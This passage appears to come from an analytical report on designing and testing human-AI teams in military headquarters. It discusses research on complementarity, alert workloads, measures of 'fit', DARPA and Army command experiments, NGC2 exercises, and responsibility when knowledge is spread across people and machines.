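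Someone also has to decide what counts as a loss, and a bad choice can make an efficient system do the wrong thing. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* describes Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, software that identified people it associated with Hamas. Staff often approved its recommendations after considering them for only 20 seconds. Junior fighters were easier to find than senior commanders and came to dominate the target lists, although they mattered less strategically. The system would look successful if it were measured by the number of targets approved. RUSI also argues that designers need to choose deliberately how much weight people and machines have in a decision, because otherwise whatever a machine can count may dominate.

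### Why the most accurate model may not be the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analysed a simple team in which a model gives a recommendation and its confidence, and a person either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the problem costs a further λ in time and effort, and the person then gets it right with probability a. Accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

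a − λ/(1 + β)

The cut-off is 75% if the person is always right, solving a case deducts half a point and a mistake deducts one point. The table uses these values to compare two invented models over 100 cases, assuming each model's stated confidence is accurate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 50 | 70 |
| Confidence in the other cases | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 82.5% | 81.5% |
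| Cases the person solves | 50 | 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Team's score | 70 | 78 |

Model A is more accurate, but its advantage is in cases where the person ignores it. Model B's team makes one more mistake and still scores higher, because the person solves 20 fewer cases. B's lead shrinks as the penalty for mistakes grows, and at nine points per mistake both teams score 50. B could therefore be the right choice for a first pass over images but the wrong one for nominating targets.

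Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score, using two artificial data sets and four real ones on lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score rose in ten of 12 comparisons, often while accuracy fell. The expected score depends on the model's confidence in the correct answer. When the researchers counted right and wrong decisions instead, the team's score fell in all eight comparisons on real data. With a simple model of hospital deaths, for example, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

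The argument that accuracy and usefulness can differ is therefore sound, but the training method did not reliably exploit the difference. The study had no human participants and assumed a rational user who trusted the model's confidence completely. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident recommendation can be dangerous in practice. The danger would be greater against an enemy, because a good decoy is one that the software confidently mistakes for a real target.

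Buyers cannot judge from a model's accuracy alone whether it will help a team. In one study, a team using a credit-risk model with 73% accuracy had an expected score of 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 a person would have scored without it. After the model was retrained to benefit the team, its predictions were uncertain in every case, so the person decided them all.

### How often combinations beat the better of the two

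In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a person and a machine complement each other if the loss when they work together is smaller than the loss of either one alone. Many studies measure only whether people do better with the machine than without it, which is a much easier test to pass.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance as a number of standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

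The average combines two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, and 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors were independent, people who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would have reached about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came much closer to that limit on the birds, perhaps because those who are good at a task also know better when to overrule a machine.

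Comparing the combinations with the better of people alone and software alone is somewhat harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. If an armed force will not let software decide on a strike, the more relevant comparison is with people alone, and the combinations did well against that baseline. The harsher comparison matters more for sorting images, where software could work unsupervised.

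Recent work mostly confirms the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

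Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. Without this feedback, AI explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the human or the AI working alone (−0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (0.3), but its uncertainty range included zero. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

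Most of this evidence concerns systems in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 analysis links some division of labour to better results, but this is also only a correlation. The averages are good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves a good machine, but they reveal little about what a better arrangement could achieve.

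Evidence on groups is scarcer. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that formal work has focused on one person and one AI, although the order in which several people and machines contribute can change the final answer. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), teams checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by it, but no better than teams without it.

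### How designers analyse the work

Designers who treat the whole system as the unit of design start with the work and decide later who does it. In one method, interdependence analysis, they go through each task and identify what the people and machines involved need from one another. An analyst may need to see why the software flagged a formation, predict when the software will fail and redirect it to another area. The software may need the analyst to report that a road has flooded. A list of who does what would leave out these needs, which become requirements for the display and the procedure.

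Cognitive work analysis is broader. Naikar and colleagues recommend it because designers can use it to prepare for situations that nobody has yet observed. The table applies its five parts to the dispersed vehicles in Pfaff's valley.

| Part of the analysis | Question | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the system for, and what limits it? | Protecting troops and civilians with a few sensors and poor roads |
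| Activity | What has to be done in situations that recur? | Deciding whether a formation threatens a planned move |
| Strategies | In what ways could it be done? | Comparing past formations, listening for radar or sending a patrol |
| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it? | Software, an imagery analyst or troops on a ridge |
| Actor competencies | What would each of them need? | The troops need a radio and a way to enter reports in the shared data |

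The fourth question is who could do the work. The answer may be several people and machines, so the troops on the ridge can take over if the drone feed fails. Naikar and colleagues give the example of an ambulance service in which software sends the nearest suitably trained crew to a heart attack. A dispatcher with time to think may notice that a less qualified crew is closer and send both. A good design lets the dispatcher do that, and the software then plans around the change.

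Designers also need a map of how information flows between people and tools, like the trace of the valley observation from sensor to order. Hutchins's detailed record of how a navigation team fixed its position is a model for such maps, but Naikar and colleagues point out that it describes one occasion and the equipment then in use. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team reorganised itself in ways the record did not cover. A headquarters therefore needs maps of how information flows during failures as well as in normal operation.

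Cognitive work analysis has helped designers plan teams for airborne command and control and for maritime surveillance aircraft. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the method for self-organising teams of people and AI, and that analysing so much of an organisation takes a lot of effort.

### Redesigning the cell that watches the valley

Suppose a cell of four analysts watches the valley with an anomaly detector. The following design is an untested illustration that applies these ideas and the evidence on how people use machine advice.

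The designer should start with how many alerts the analysts have time to review, because more alerts can lead them to find fewer attacks, as the earlier comparison of two detectors showed. Three analysts who each need about three minutes per alert can review about 60 an hour. If alerts arrive independently, a threshold that produces an average of 60 an hour would overload them in almost half of all hours, and one that produces an average of 48 would overload them in about one hour in 25. Alerts will cluster during an attack, so the cell also needs a rule for which to open first, and the commander's display should show how many are unopened.

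The fourth analyst works from radio signals and supply reports and writes down a judgment before seeing the detector's output. This analyst examines the formations most likely to lead to action, mixed with some that the detector did not flag, so that being asked about a formation does not reveal whether the detector flagged it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the timing of independent judgments among the choices that designers of human-AI research systems should make, and it matters as much here. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people working without AI were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. Choosing the right answer whenever the two differed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. But people who saw AI assistance corrected fewer of its errors, and the methods tested for choosing between people and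 AI did not consistently improve accuracy.

The fourth analyst's sources also have to fail in different ways from the images, just as separate models protect several headquarters only if they make different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that the gain from combining people and models depends on both their accuracy and how their errors are correlated. The cell therefore needs to know how often an enemy who deceives its cameras also sends false radio traffic.

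When the two judgments differ, the cell keeps both explanations on the display, along with the observation that would best distinguish them. If one analyst suspects air defences and another suspects flooded ground, a drone should look for standing water before it takes a sharper picture of the same vehicles. An officer who did not write the assessment then explains it to the commander, including what would change it. Army staffs already do something similar in back briefs, in which subordinates explain to a commander in detail how they intend to carry out a mission, so that any misunderstandings are found before it starts (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). Once the cell learns what the vehicles were doing, it tells everyone who assessed them, since Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people may need feedback to learn when to trust a machine.

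The display should show how old the information about each item is, in a form that suits the object. If launchers of a certain type stay in one place for 40 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there is 61% 20 minutes after it was seen and 5% after two hours. A building's use can change, as it had in Minab, so for buildings the display should put the date of the classification beside the date of the newest image and block a nomination until someone has compared the two.

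The last change prepares the cell for losing its network. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because controls that compensate for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. A failed sensor feed produces no alerts, which looks the same as a quiet valley, so the display must distinguish "nothing found" from "nothing received". The analysts also update a paper map every half hour and regularly work a shift from it. Without that practice, they would have to build up their picture of the valley after the network failed.

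These changes affect one another. If checking the age of the data adds a minute to each review, the three analysts can handle 45 alerts an hour instead of 60. The developers must then raise the threshold, or the headquarters must find a fourth analyst. If different offices are responsible for the display, the threshold and the staffing, nobody may notice that the added check requires one of these other changes.

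### How small a staff can be

AI could also let commanders cut headquarters staff. The article in War on the Rocks argues for smaller staffs with more expertise per officer. Smaller staffs need less equipment and give off fewer radio signals, so they are harder to find and can move more easily. They may also work faster, because each added specialist section has to coordinate with the others. Going from ten sections to six, for example, reduces the number of possible pairs to keep consistent from 45 to 15.

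Dispersal protects a headquarters only if its parts can replace one another. Suppose an enemy has a 30% chance of destroying one large command post in a day, or a 15% chance of destroying each of three small ones. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing all three posts is only 0.3%, but the chance of losing at least one is 39%. If each post has a specialist the others lack, such as the only person who can plan fires or read radar images, losing any post could stop the work, and the dispersed headquarters is more fragile than the large one. Safe dispersal therefore requires spare people who can take over the lost work, and a smaller staff has fewer of them.

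Having fewer people also reduces informal checking. If each person who sees a report has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake, independently of the others, ten people will catch it 89% of the time and four people 59%. The real difference may be smaller, since people in one room influence each other and may all assume someone else has checked. Counting those people's time as waste merely because no procedure tells them to check would still be a mistake.

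War on the Rocks proposes cutting mainly the people who gather data and assemble briefings, and keeping those with the experience to challenge the results. That is a sensible start, but junior officers would lose the practice that teaches them to recognise a bad estimate. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the next generation of plant operators. Planners should include the cost of teaching those skills another way when they decide which staff to cut.

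The article also suggests testing different staff designs in one headquarters. Until someone runs such a trial, moderate cuts in routine production are easier to justify than a very small headquarters, because a staff can restore a briefing team faster than it can replace experienced officers.

### Whether anyone can buy or build a whole system

If the design problem covers a whole headquarters, it may end up as nobody's job, whereas an engineer can at least deliver an accurate detector. A contract can require the detector to find 95% of the launchers in an agreed set of images, but it is hard to write one that requires headquarters staff to understand what is happening in a valley. The supplier does not choose the analysts, train the commander or decide how long people work, and will not accept a penalty for what they do. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational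 Design*, list people, structure, processes, incentives and leadership as factors that all affect one another when the military adopts AI, and no engineer controls any of them.

The number of possible designs adds to the difficulty. With only four options each for the model, threshold, display, staffing and procedure, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing one a day would take almost three years. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which at that rate is enough time to test about 3% of the combinations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to do it or directing money to it.

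These points are decisive against a contract that simply demands the best possible system. They do not rule out dividing a goal for the whole system into limits for its parts, as aircraft makers do with weight. No supplier is responsible for an airliner's total weight, but each has a limit for its own component, and the aircraft maker keeps the sum within bounds. For the cell in the valley, the contract could set these requirements:

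- no more than 48 alerts an hour on average in an agreed test, with a minimum share of the real targets among them
- an age for every item on the display
- a clear warning when a sensor feed stops
- a threshold that the headquarters can change itself
- a record of which alerts people opened and for how long.

An engineer can build each of these, and a tester can check it. The headquarters would be responsible for having three trained reviewers on every shift and for practising with the paper map. One named officer would need the authority to change the threshold, the staffing and the procedure together, because otherwise the limits would stay fixed after the conditions they were based on had changed.

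People's attention is harder to budget than weight, since a tired analyst may need five minutes for an alert that took three minutes in the morning. The limits will therefore be wrong at first, and the officer will have to correct them from the cell's records. Even with a new model every month, the officer can keep most of the design and check whether the new model stays within the alert limit, finds enough of the targets and leaves the reviewers enough time to judge what it flags.

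## Measuring and testing the whole system

A headquarters can stay within its limits on alerts and staffing and still mistake a feint for an attack. Pfaff proposes 13 measures of what he calls fit, which is how well people and machines together suit the situation in which they have to fight. The measures are a useful list of things to look for, but several depend on the staff's opinion of their own work, and he gives no data showing that headquarters with higher scores make better decisions. Some of the best evidence on how to test a headquarters comes from experiments that the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran between 2004 and 2008.

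### Organisms and headquarters

The idea of fit comes from biology. Boyd, who devised the observe-orient-decide-act loop, compared military organisations to living things that compete for scarce resources and survive by adapting. Each needs a model of its surroundings and has to keep building new models as those surroundings change. Pfaff adds the example of a mosquito, which knows far less than a person but can sense what it needs and what threatens it. By the same reasoning, a headquarters with simple software might fit a slow campaign in open desert better than one with advanced software fits a battle in a city.

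A headquarters has to do well in two directions of fit, which Pfaff takes from Searle's work on rationality. A belief should match the world, so if the staff believe there is an air defence battery in the valley and there is none, they should change the belief. An intention succeeds when the world comes to match it, so if they intend to destroy a battery that is still there, they should act or give up the intention.

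Organisms also change their surroundings, sometimes to their own harm. In a story Pfaff retells, hunters of the ancient Natufian culture killed only the largest male gazelles. The gazelles became smaller with each generation until the herd could no longer feed the hunters. A headquarters might make a similar mistake if it gave all its image searches to software and eventually had no analyst who could tell when the software was failing. Measures of fit are supposed to reveal such a decline early.

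### Scoring the picture of the valley

Representational fit is how well a headquarters perceives its surroundings and presents them to the people in it. Pfaff lists six measures of it but leaves most of the practical details open. The table applies each measure to the dispersed vehicles and suggests who could score it and when.

| Measure | What to record in the valley | Who could score it, and when |
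|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How far the vehicles' displayed positions are from their true ones, and how old each position is | Exercise controllers, at set times in a simulation |
| Efficiency and survivability | Power and bandwidth used, and how easily an enemy could detect the signals | Signals engineers, during a field exercise |
| Scalability and flexibility | Time needed to add a drone feed or link the vehicles to supply reports | Data engineers, whenever a new source arrives |
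| Anomaly and trend detection | Unusual formations found, missed and wrongly flagged | Developers, on past cases with known answers |
| Uncertainty representation | Whether stated confidence matches results, and how often the model meets conditions outside its training data | Developers, over many cases |
| Intelligibility | Whether analysts can explain the alert and say what would change their minds | Outside observers, before anyone knows the answer |

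Only intelligibility depends mainly on opinion. Pfaff would judge it by whether the system's output leads to action that the commander and staff consider effective. This is an easier test than the one in the table.

For anomaly detection he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. Of the two detectors compared earlier, A would score 0.02 and B would score 0.24. That ranking is correct for a staff who can review 1,000 alerts a day, but a staff large enough to review all of A's alerts could find more targets with A. F1 measures only the detector, so a test of the whole system also has to account for how many alerts the staff can review.

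### Scoring the explanations

Inferential fit is how well a headquarters forms, tests and revises explanations. It has four measures: plausibility, coherence, contextual fit and action-guiding value.

The staff would score plausibility much as in an analysis of competing hypotheses, rating how well a feint, a hidden battery and flooded ground each explain the evidence. Pfaff would also include the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. In the valley, the analysts could repeat the scoring whenever an important report arrived.

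Coherence means that an explanation does not contradict itself or what the headquarters already knows. A hidden missile battery might explain the spacing well but be hard to believe if the only road into the valley cannot carry missile launchers. An engineer officer could check the road before the staff present the explanation to the commander.

Contextual fit is whether the explanation reflects what matters in the present situation. If wide spacing meant a feint last year because the enemy had no long-range missiles, it may mean something else now that the enemy has them. An officer who did not write the explanation could score contextual fit each time the enemy's equipment or behaviour changes.

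Action-guiding value combines the other three scores and compares them with the commander's threshold for acting. A commander might want strong support for an explanation before ordering a strike but accept much weaker support before delaying some helicopters. The commander would set the threshold before the staff present their scores. Pfaff acknowledges that the threshold is subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander will take.

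These four measures assess reasoning while nobody in the headquarters knows the answer. That is fair to the staff, since good reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion. However, a skilled enemy will supply evidence that makes a false explanation plausible, coherent and well suited to the situation. A staff that falls for a good deception could score very highly, and only someone who knows the truth, such as an exercise controller, could see the mistake.

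### Scoring decisions and learning

The last group, output and adaptability fit, consists of output quality, feedback responsiveness and reassessment capacity. For output quality, Pfaff uses eight criteria that Douglas Peters and colleagues set out in *Battle of Cognition* (2008), a book about the DARPA and Army command experiments:

- Appropriateness: the decision suits the commander's aims and understanding of the situation.
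- Correctness: it is consistent with what was really there.
- Timeliness: it comes soon enough to be effective.
- Completeness: it takes account of the relevant features of the situation.
- Relevance: it serves the mission's objectives.
- Confidence: how sure the decision-maker is.
- Outcome consistency: the result is the one intended.
- Criticality: how much the decision contributes to the mission's success.

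Suppose the commander delays the helicopters because of a suspected air defence battery. An observer in the operations centre could record the time of the decision and the commander's reasons and confidence when the commander makes it. The observer can't judge whether the decision was correct until someone learns whether the battery existed. If it did not, the decision was incorrect but may still have been appropriate, given the radar signal. High confidence is a good sign only when the decision is also correct, so adding the eight scores together would be a mistake. Peters and colleagues warned that the criteria are of little use without the background to a decision and the reasons for it.

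Feedback responsiveness is how well the headquarters learns from new information. If a patrol reports that the ground is flooded, a data engineer could use the system's logs to measure how long that fact takes to reach the model, the displays and the plan. Reassessment capacity is the ability to come up with new options and goals and anticipate their consequences. After the exercise, reviewers could check whether the staff reconsidered the delay once the radar signal stopped. NATO SAS-085, a research group, studied a related property, agility in command and control. It used past cases and simulations as evidence and still listed more rigorous measurement among its priorities.

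### Agreement between commander and machine

Pfaff also makes "cognitive resonance" a design standard. The term comes from Putnoki and Orosz (2025), in *Evaluation and Adaptive Complexity of Cognitive Information Systems*, a short review of software for business managers. They define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). They also list six areas to assess: learning, perception, reasoning, interaction, memory and efficiency. They suggest that developers and users could score these areas, but give no formula for resonance and no trial results.

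Some agreement of this kind is necessary. If the commander has decided to keep the fighting away from a village, a plan that goes through it is useless, however well it predicts the enemy. But software can also raise its resonance by agreeing with a mistaken commander. Suppose resonance is the share of cases in which the software and the commander agree, and a commander judges 100 formations as either feints or real threats and is right about 60. Software that always agrees with the commander would have a resonance of 1 and also be right 60 times. Software that is right 80 times, with errors independent of the commander's, would agree only 56 times (48 when both are right and 8 when both are wrong), giving it a resonance of 0.56.

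Because the preferences in the definition are "evolving", the score could rise just as much when a commander gives in to automation bias as when they change their mind in response to good evidence. To tell these apart, a tester would need to know the commander's view before and after the advice, as well as the right answer.

Searle's two directions of fit suggest a better rule. The software's recommendations should match the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept, but its estimates of the enemy should match the facts. Testers could measure resonance for goals and accuracy for everything else.

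### Why the staff's own ratings are not enough

In June 2004 the Army simulated a future division at Fort Knox, Kentucky, partly to find out whether networked command tools gave commanders a shared understanding of a battle. For *Battle Command Teams' Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models* (Sterling and Burns, 2005), commanders at several levels rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale. They also chose the two most significant threats to the operation from a list of 22.

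Division and brigade commanders rated their understanding at around 70% of the maximum, and battalion and company commanders at 80% to 90%. Their agreement about the threats was much lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 among the division and brigade commanders, and more often than not around 0.5 or lower in the battalion team.

The two scales are not directly comparable, since a rating of five out of seven counts as 71%, and people choosing from 22 threats can easily differ. Commanders in different places may also face different threats. The players could act as they liked, so there was no correct answer to compare theirs with, and the teams were new and had little training. Still, the result shows that a high self-rating can hide a serious difference. One afternoon, the division commander switched from the current objective to a battle two days away, and the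 brigade commanders did not seem to notice. They agreed with one another more than usual, but with their commander less than usual.

Because a single decision is hard to judge, Pfaff argues that commanders and staffs should rescore all the measures in every cycle and see how the scores change. This helps more when the scores come from logs and known results than when they come from opinions. During the Fort Knox experiment, the higher commanders' ratings of their own understanding rose slightly, but their agreement did not improve substantially. Tracking only the self-ratings would have made the headquarters appear to be learning to work together.

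Pfaff also says that a full assessment is possible only after a decision has been carried out, and that a headquarters needs only a "good-enough" fit, meaning a better fit than its competitors have. That may be true of war, but it does not help an army that has to choose a system beforehand. Victory is also weak evidence of good fit. As Pfaff notes, mosquitoes make up for their weaknesses by breeding in large numbers, and an army with enough artillery can win despite a confused headquarters. Researchers can learn what the headquarters contributed only by running repeated trials of the same force with different headquarters.

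### DARPA's simulated battles

The experiments behind *Battle of Cognition* were part of DARPA's Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme, which ran from 2004 to 2007. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes how US soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles with a prototype command system and fought simulated battles against military professionals playing the enemy. The researchers recorded what was on the battlefield, what the sensors had detected and what the soldiers understood, so they could tell whether soldiers had misread information or never received it.

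Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They often dismissed or misinterpreted correct reports and overestimated how complete their picture was. They also lost track of which areas their sensors had covered, so an empty part of the map could mean that there was no enemy or that nobody had looked. Testing only the display's accuracy would have missed most of these errors.

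In one experiment, collaboration improved the commander's understanding in three of seven episodes, distracted the commander from something more important in two, and reinforced a wrong interpretation in the other two. Seven episodes are too few to estimate how often collaboration does harm, but they show why testers should not count messages or meetings as successes in themselves. Because everyone could see the same screen, commanders also assumed that subordinates understood their intent, but the subordinates could not work it out from the screen.

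These results come from one prototype and one kind of force, which had light armour and many sensors. They show where understanding broke down, but not whether another design would have done better. A second DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), included a comparison.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments, held in 2005. A commander fought a simulated city battle twice, several days apart, once with four experienced staff predicting the enemy's moves and recommending actions, and once with software doing this instead. The order varied, and the people playing the enemy did not know which version they were facing. The design is good because the commander, mission and starting positions were the same in each pair of battles.

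In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with the staff. The reported significance was 81%, well below the 95% that researchers usually require. Across both experiments, the software scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two were equally good, the software would do at least that well about 24% of the time. If the reported standard deviation of 10 points describes the differences between paired scores, an experiment would need nearly 80 pairs to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of 3.2 points.

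The results on prediction were clearer. The staff's estimates of future enemy positions were on average about twice as far off as the software's. Of the enemy's nine attempted feints, the software identified four and the staff three, too small a difference to mean much. Kott and colleagues add that commanders got better battle scores when estimates of the enemy were more accurate. This is some evidence that fidelity, one of the things Pfaff wants to measure, matters to the outcome. Similar evidence for his other measures would be valuable.

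RAID made the task easier than a real battle in one important way, because both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit. It also required commanders to follow the software's general recommendations, so the experiment did not show whether they could tell good advice from bad. RAID compared the staff with the software, but no commander had both, so it could not measure how well they worked together.

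An Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tested something closer to a full headquarters. It gave the same planning tasks to two teams of eight officers, one working by hand and the other using software. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), observers found no evidence that the software encouraged formulaic planning, which had been one of the main worries. But because only one team used each method, any difference between the plans could have come from the officers rather than the software.

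### A test that could show a system effect

To show that connections matter, a test has to keep the people and the software the same and change only how they work together. For example, it can vary who answers first, with the cell of four analysts seeing the software's explanation at once in one arrangement and writing down their own first in the other. The test also needs people working alone and software working alone for comparison.

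The test would use the same simulated incidents for every arrangement, and the exercise controllers would know the right answer to each. No crew should see the same incident twice, so different crews would handle each incident under different arrangements, in varying order. This avoids the practice effect that could have influenced the first Nellis sprint. The figures in the table are invented and show the percentage of incidents in which the final decision was right.

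| | Normal conditions | Old data | Deception | Lost link | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70 | 62 | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Software alone | 75 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 80 |
| Together, software answers first | 80 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 76 |
| Together, people answer first | 85 | 58 | 60 | 55 | 82 |

Under normal conditions, people with the software do better than people alone, and the difference is what the software adds to this staff. They also do better than the software alone, and that difference is what the staff add. The last two rows have the same people and software, so the five-point difference between them is the system effect.

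In the old-data trials, the controllers leave some out-of-date reports in the system, like the database entry for the school in Minab. People working without the software lose eight points, while people who see its answer first lose 35 and end up well below them. That would suggest that the software presents old information convincingly and the staff stop checking its age. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that an assessment can lose its relevance before anyone carries out the decision based on it. The paper proposes keeping a headquarters in step with events but offers no way to measure this. Testers could record the age of the most important report at the moment of each simulated strike.

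In the deception trials, the enemy places decoys and sends false radio traffic. Comparing these trials with otherwise identical ones without deception isolates its effect. Testers should falsify only the camera evidence in some trials and both the camera and radio evidence in others, to measure how much protection a second source gives.

In the lost-link trials, the cell loses access to its shared data halfway through an incident. In the invented results, both combined arrangements then do worse than people alone. Testers could check whether lack of practice is the reason by giving some crews regular sessions with paper maps. They should also continue the trial after the link returns. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that AI that takes over during a break in communications should log its decisions and how certain it was. Testers could measure how long the staff need to read the log and correctly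 describe what happened.

For the last column, developers replace the model but keep the same staff, display and procedures. The new model scores five points higher on its own, but crews who see its answers first score four points lower than before. They may have learned when to distrust the old model but not yet where the new one goes wrong. People working without the model are the control. If their score also changed, the incidents or the crews would probably have differed in some other way. A second round a few weeks later would show whether the problem disappears with experience.

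If results are independent, a test like this would need about 900 incidents in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference under normal conditions, at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting the 13-point difference with old data would take about 230 in each. Tests under difficult conditions may therefore need fewer incidents to detect system effects, and may also be more important. If each crew handled ten short incidents a day, ten crews could complete the old-data comparison in about a week. In practice they would need somewhat longer, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

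Small cells in a simulator cannot show everything that happens in a division. But a large exercise may produce only a few comparable decisions, so it is a poor way to estimate percentages. It is more useful for finding failures that small tests miss, such as two sections that each think the other is checking a report.

### What Ivy Sting has tested

The Army has been testing Next Generation Command and Control mainly through large exercises. The 4th Infantry Division held the first two Ivy Sting exercises in September and November 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). In the fourth, in January and February 2026, special forces sent targeting data directly into the division's process for directing artillery and other fires. They did this with poor and intermittent communications, according to *10th Special Forces Group and 4th Infantry Division team up* (Harr, 2026). The exercise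 showed that the data could get through in conditions closer to war than a perfect network, but not whether the division's staff made worse decisions than they would have with a good connection.

The fifth exercise used the system across 35 "mission threads", or sequences of tasks carried out from start to finish, according to DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026). In a parallel exercise called Lightning Surge 2, the 25th Infantry Division sent artillery missions digitally from sensor to gun. A sergeant major told DVIDS that this was "taking out the element of human error", because soldiers no longer had to enter the data by hand.

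Automatic transfer of positions removes typing errors, which can be fatal in artillery, but a soldier who types in a position may also notice that it is in the wrong valley. To find out which effect is larger, controllers could put a false position into a simulated mission, record whether anyone stops the mission before the guns fire, and then repeat the test with the older procedure. Counting completed missions would not be enough, because the count would include those aimed at the wrong place.

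The largest demonstration of NGC2 so far took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during the exercise Project Convergence-Capstone 6. Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment* reports that senior officials then said they were getting ready to field the system more widely. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Army had announced plans a month earlier to link two divisions by the end of the year, with the defence company Anduril in the lead. Once two divisions depend on the same data, an error in it can mislead both, so a test of the link should introduce an error in one division and check whether the other catches it.

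### Official testing

The Pentagon has had difficulty testing other systems as a whole. Its independent operational test office, DOT&E, reported that nobody did operational testing on the whole joint cyber-warfare architecture in fiscal year 2024 or 2025, while developers continued to update its components on separate schedules. US Cyber Command has since improved how it sets requirements for the whole architecture and chosen a lead organisation to test it. DOT&E also found gaps in the military's ability to test long-range, networked "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

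The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed joint command and control in April 2025. The review's title, *Further Progress Hinges on Establishing a Comprehensive Framework*, states its main conclusion. A framework could make exercises easier to compare, but only if it specifies outcomes such as correct decisions as well as connections between systems.

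In a separate report on Pentagon testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers when officials plan a purchase, asking users for feedback throughout, and testing in repeated rounds, including with "digital twins" (detailed computer models of a system). The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated rounds would suit command software that changes every month. A digital twin of the network could show what happens when a link fails, but it would need real people, or a well-tested model of them, to show how the staff would respond.

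DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* recommends combining data from separate test events and checking simulations carefully, because live tests cannot cover every combat situation. Combining data is harder for a headquarters than for a missile. If the Army changes the model, the display and half the staff between two Ivy Sting exercises, the combined results would not match any headquarters that was actually tested. Testers would have to record which version of each part was in use, and ideally keep one cell unchanged for comparison.

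There may be fewer people to test the whole system. According to Legis1, GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited the test office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's oversight list covered 173 weapon programmes in 2025, and its staff worried that some weapons could reach troops with unresolved problems.

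## Responsibility when no one person holds the knowledge

If software reaches troops with a fault that no tester found, and the fault contributes to a wrongful death, investigators may not find anyone who knew about it. Pfaff raises this problem at the end of his monograph and leaves it open. He argues that knowledge in an AI-enabled headquarters emerges from people and machines together, so investigators can no longer simply attribute it to one commander. In steps, the worry is this:

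1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that they were causing or allowing it.
2. In a distributed system, the knowledge that would have prevented the harm may be in nobody's head.
3. In that case, nobody knew.
4. Nobody should have known either, because no one person could have put the knowledge together.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

A person can be at fault for missing one small piece of the explanation, even if nobody could have seen all of it. This makes the claim that nobody should have known the weakest part of the argument that no one is responsible.

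### The road that looked safe

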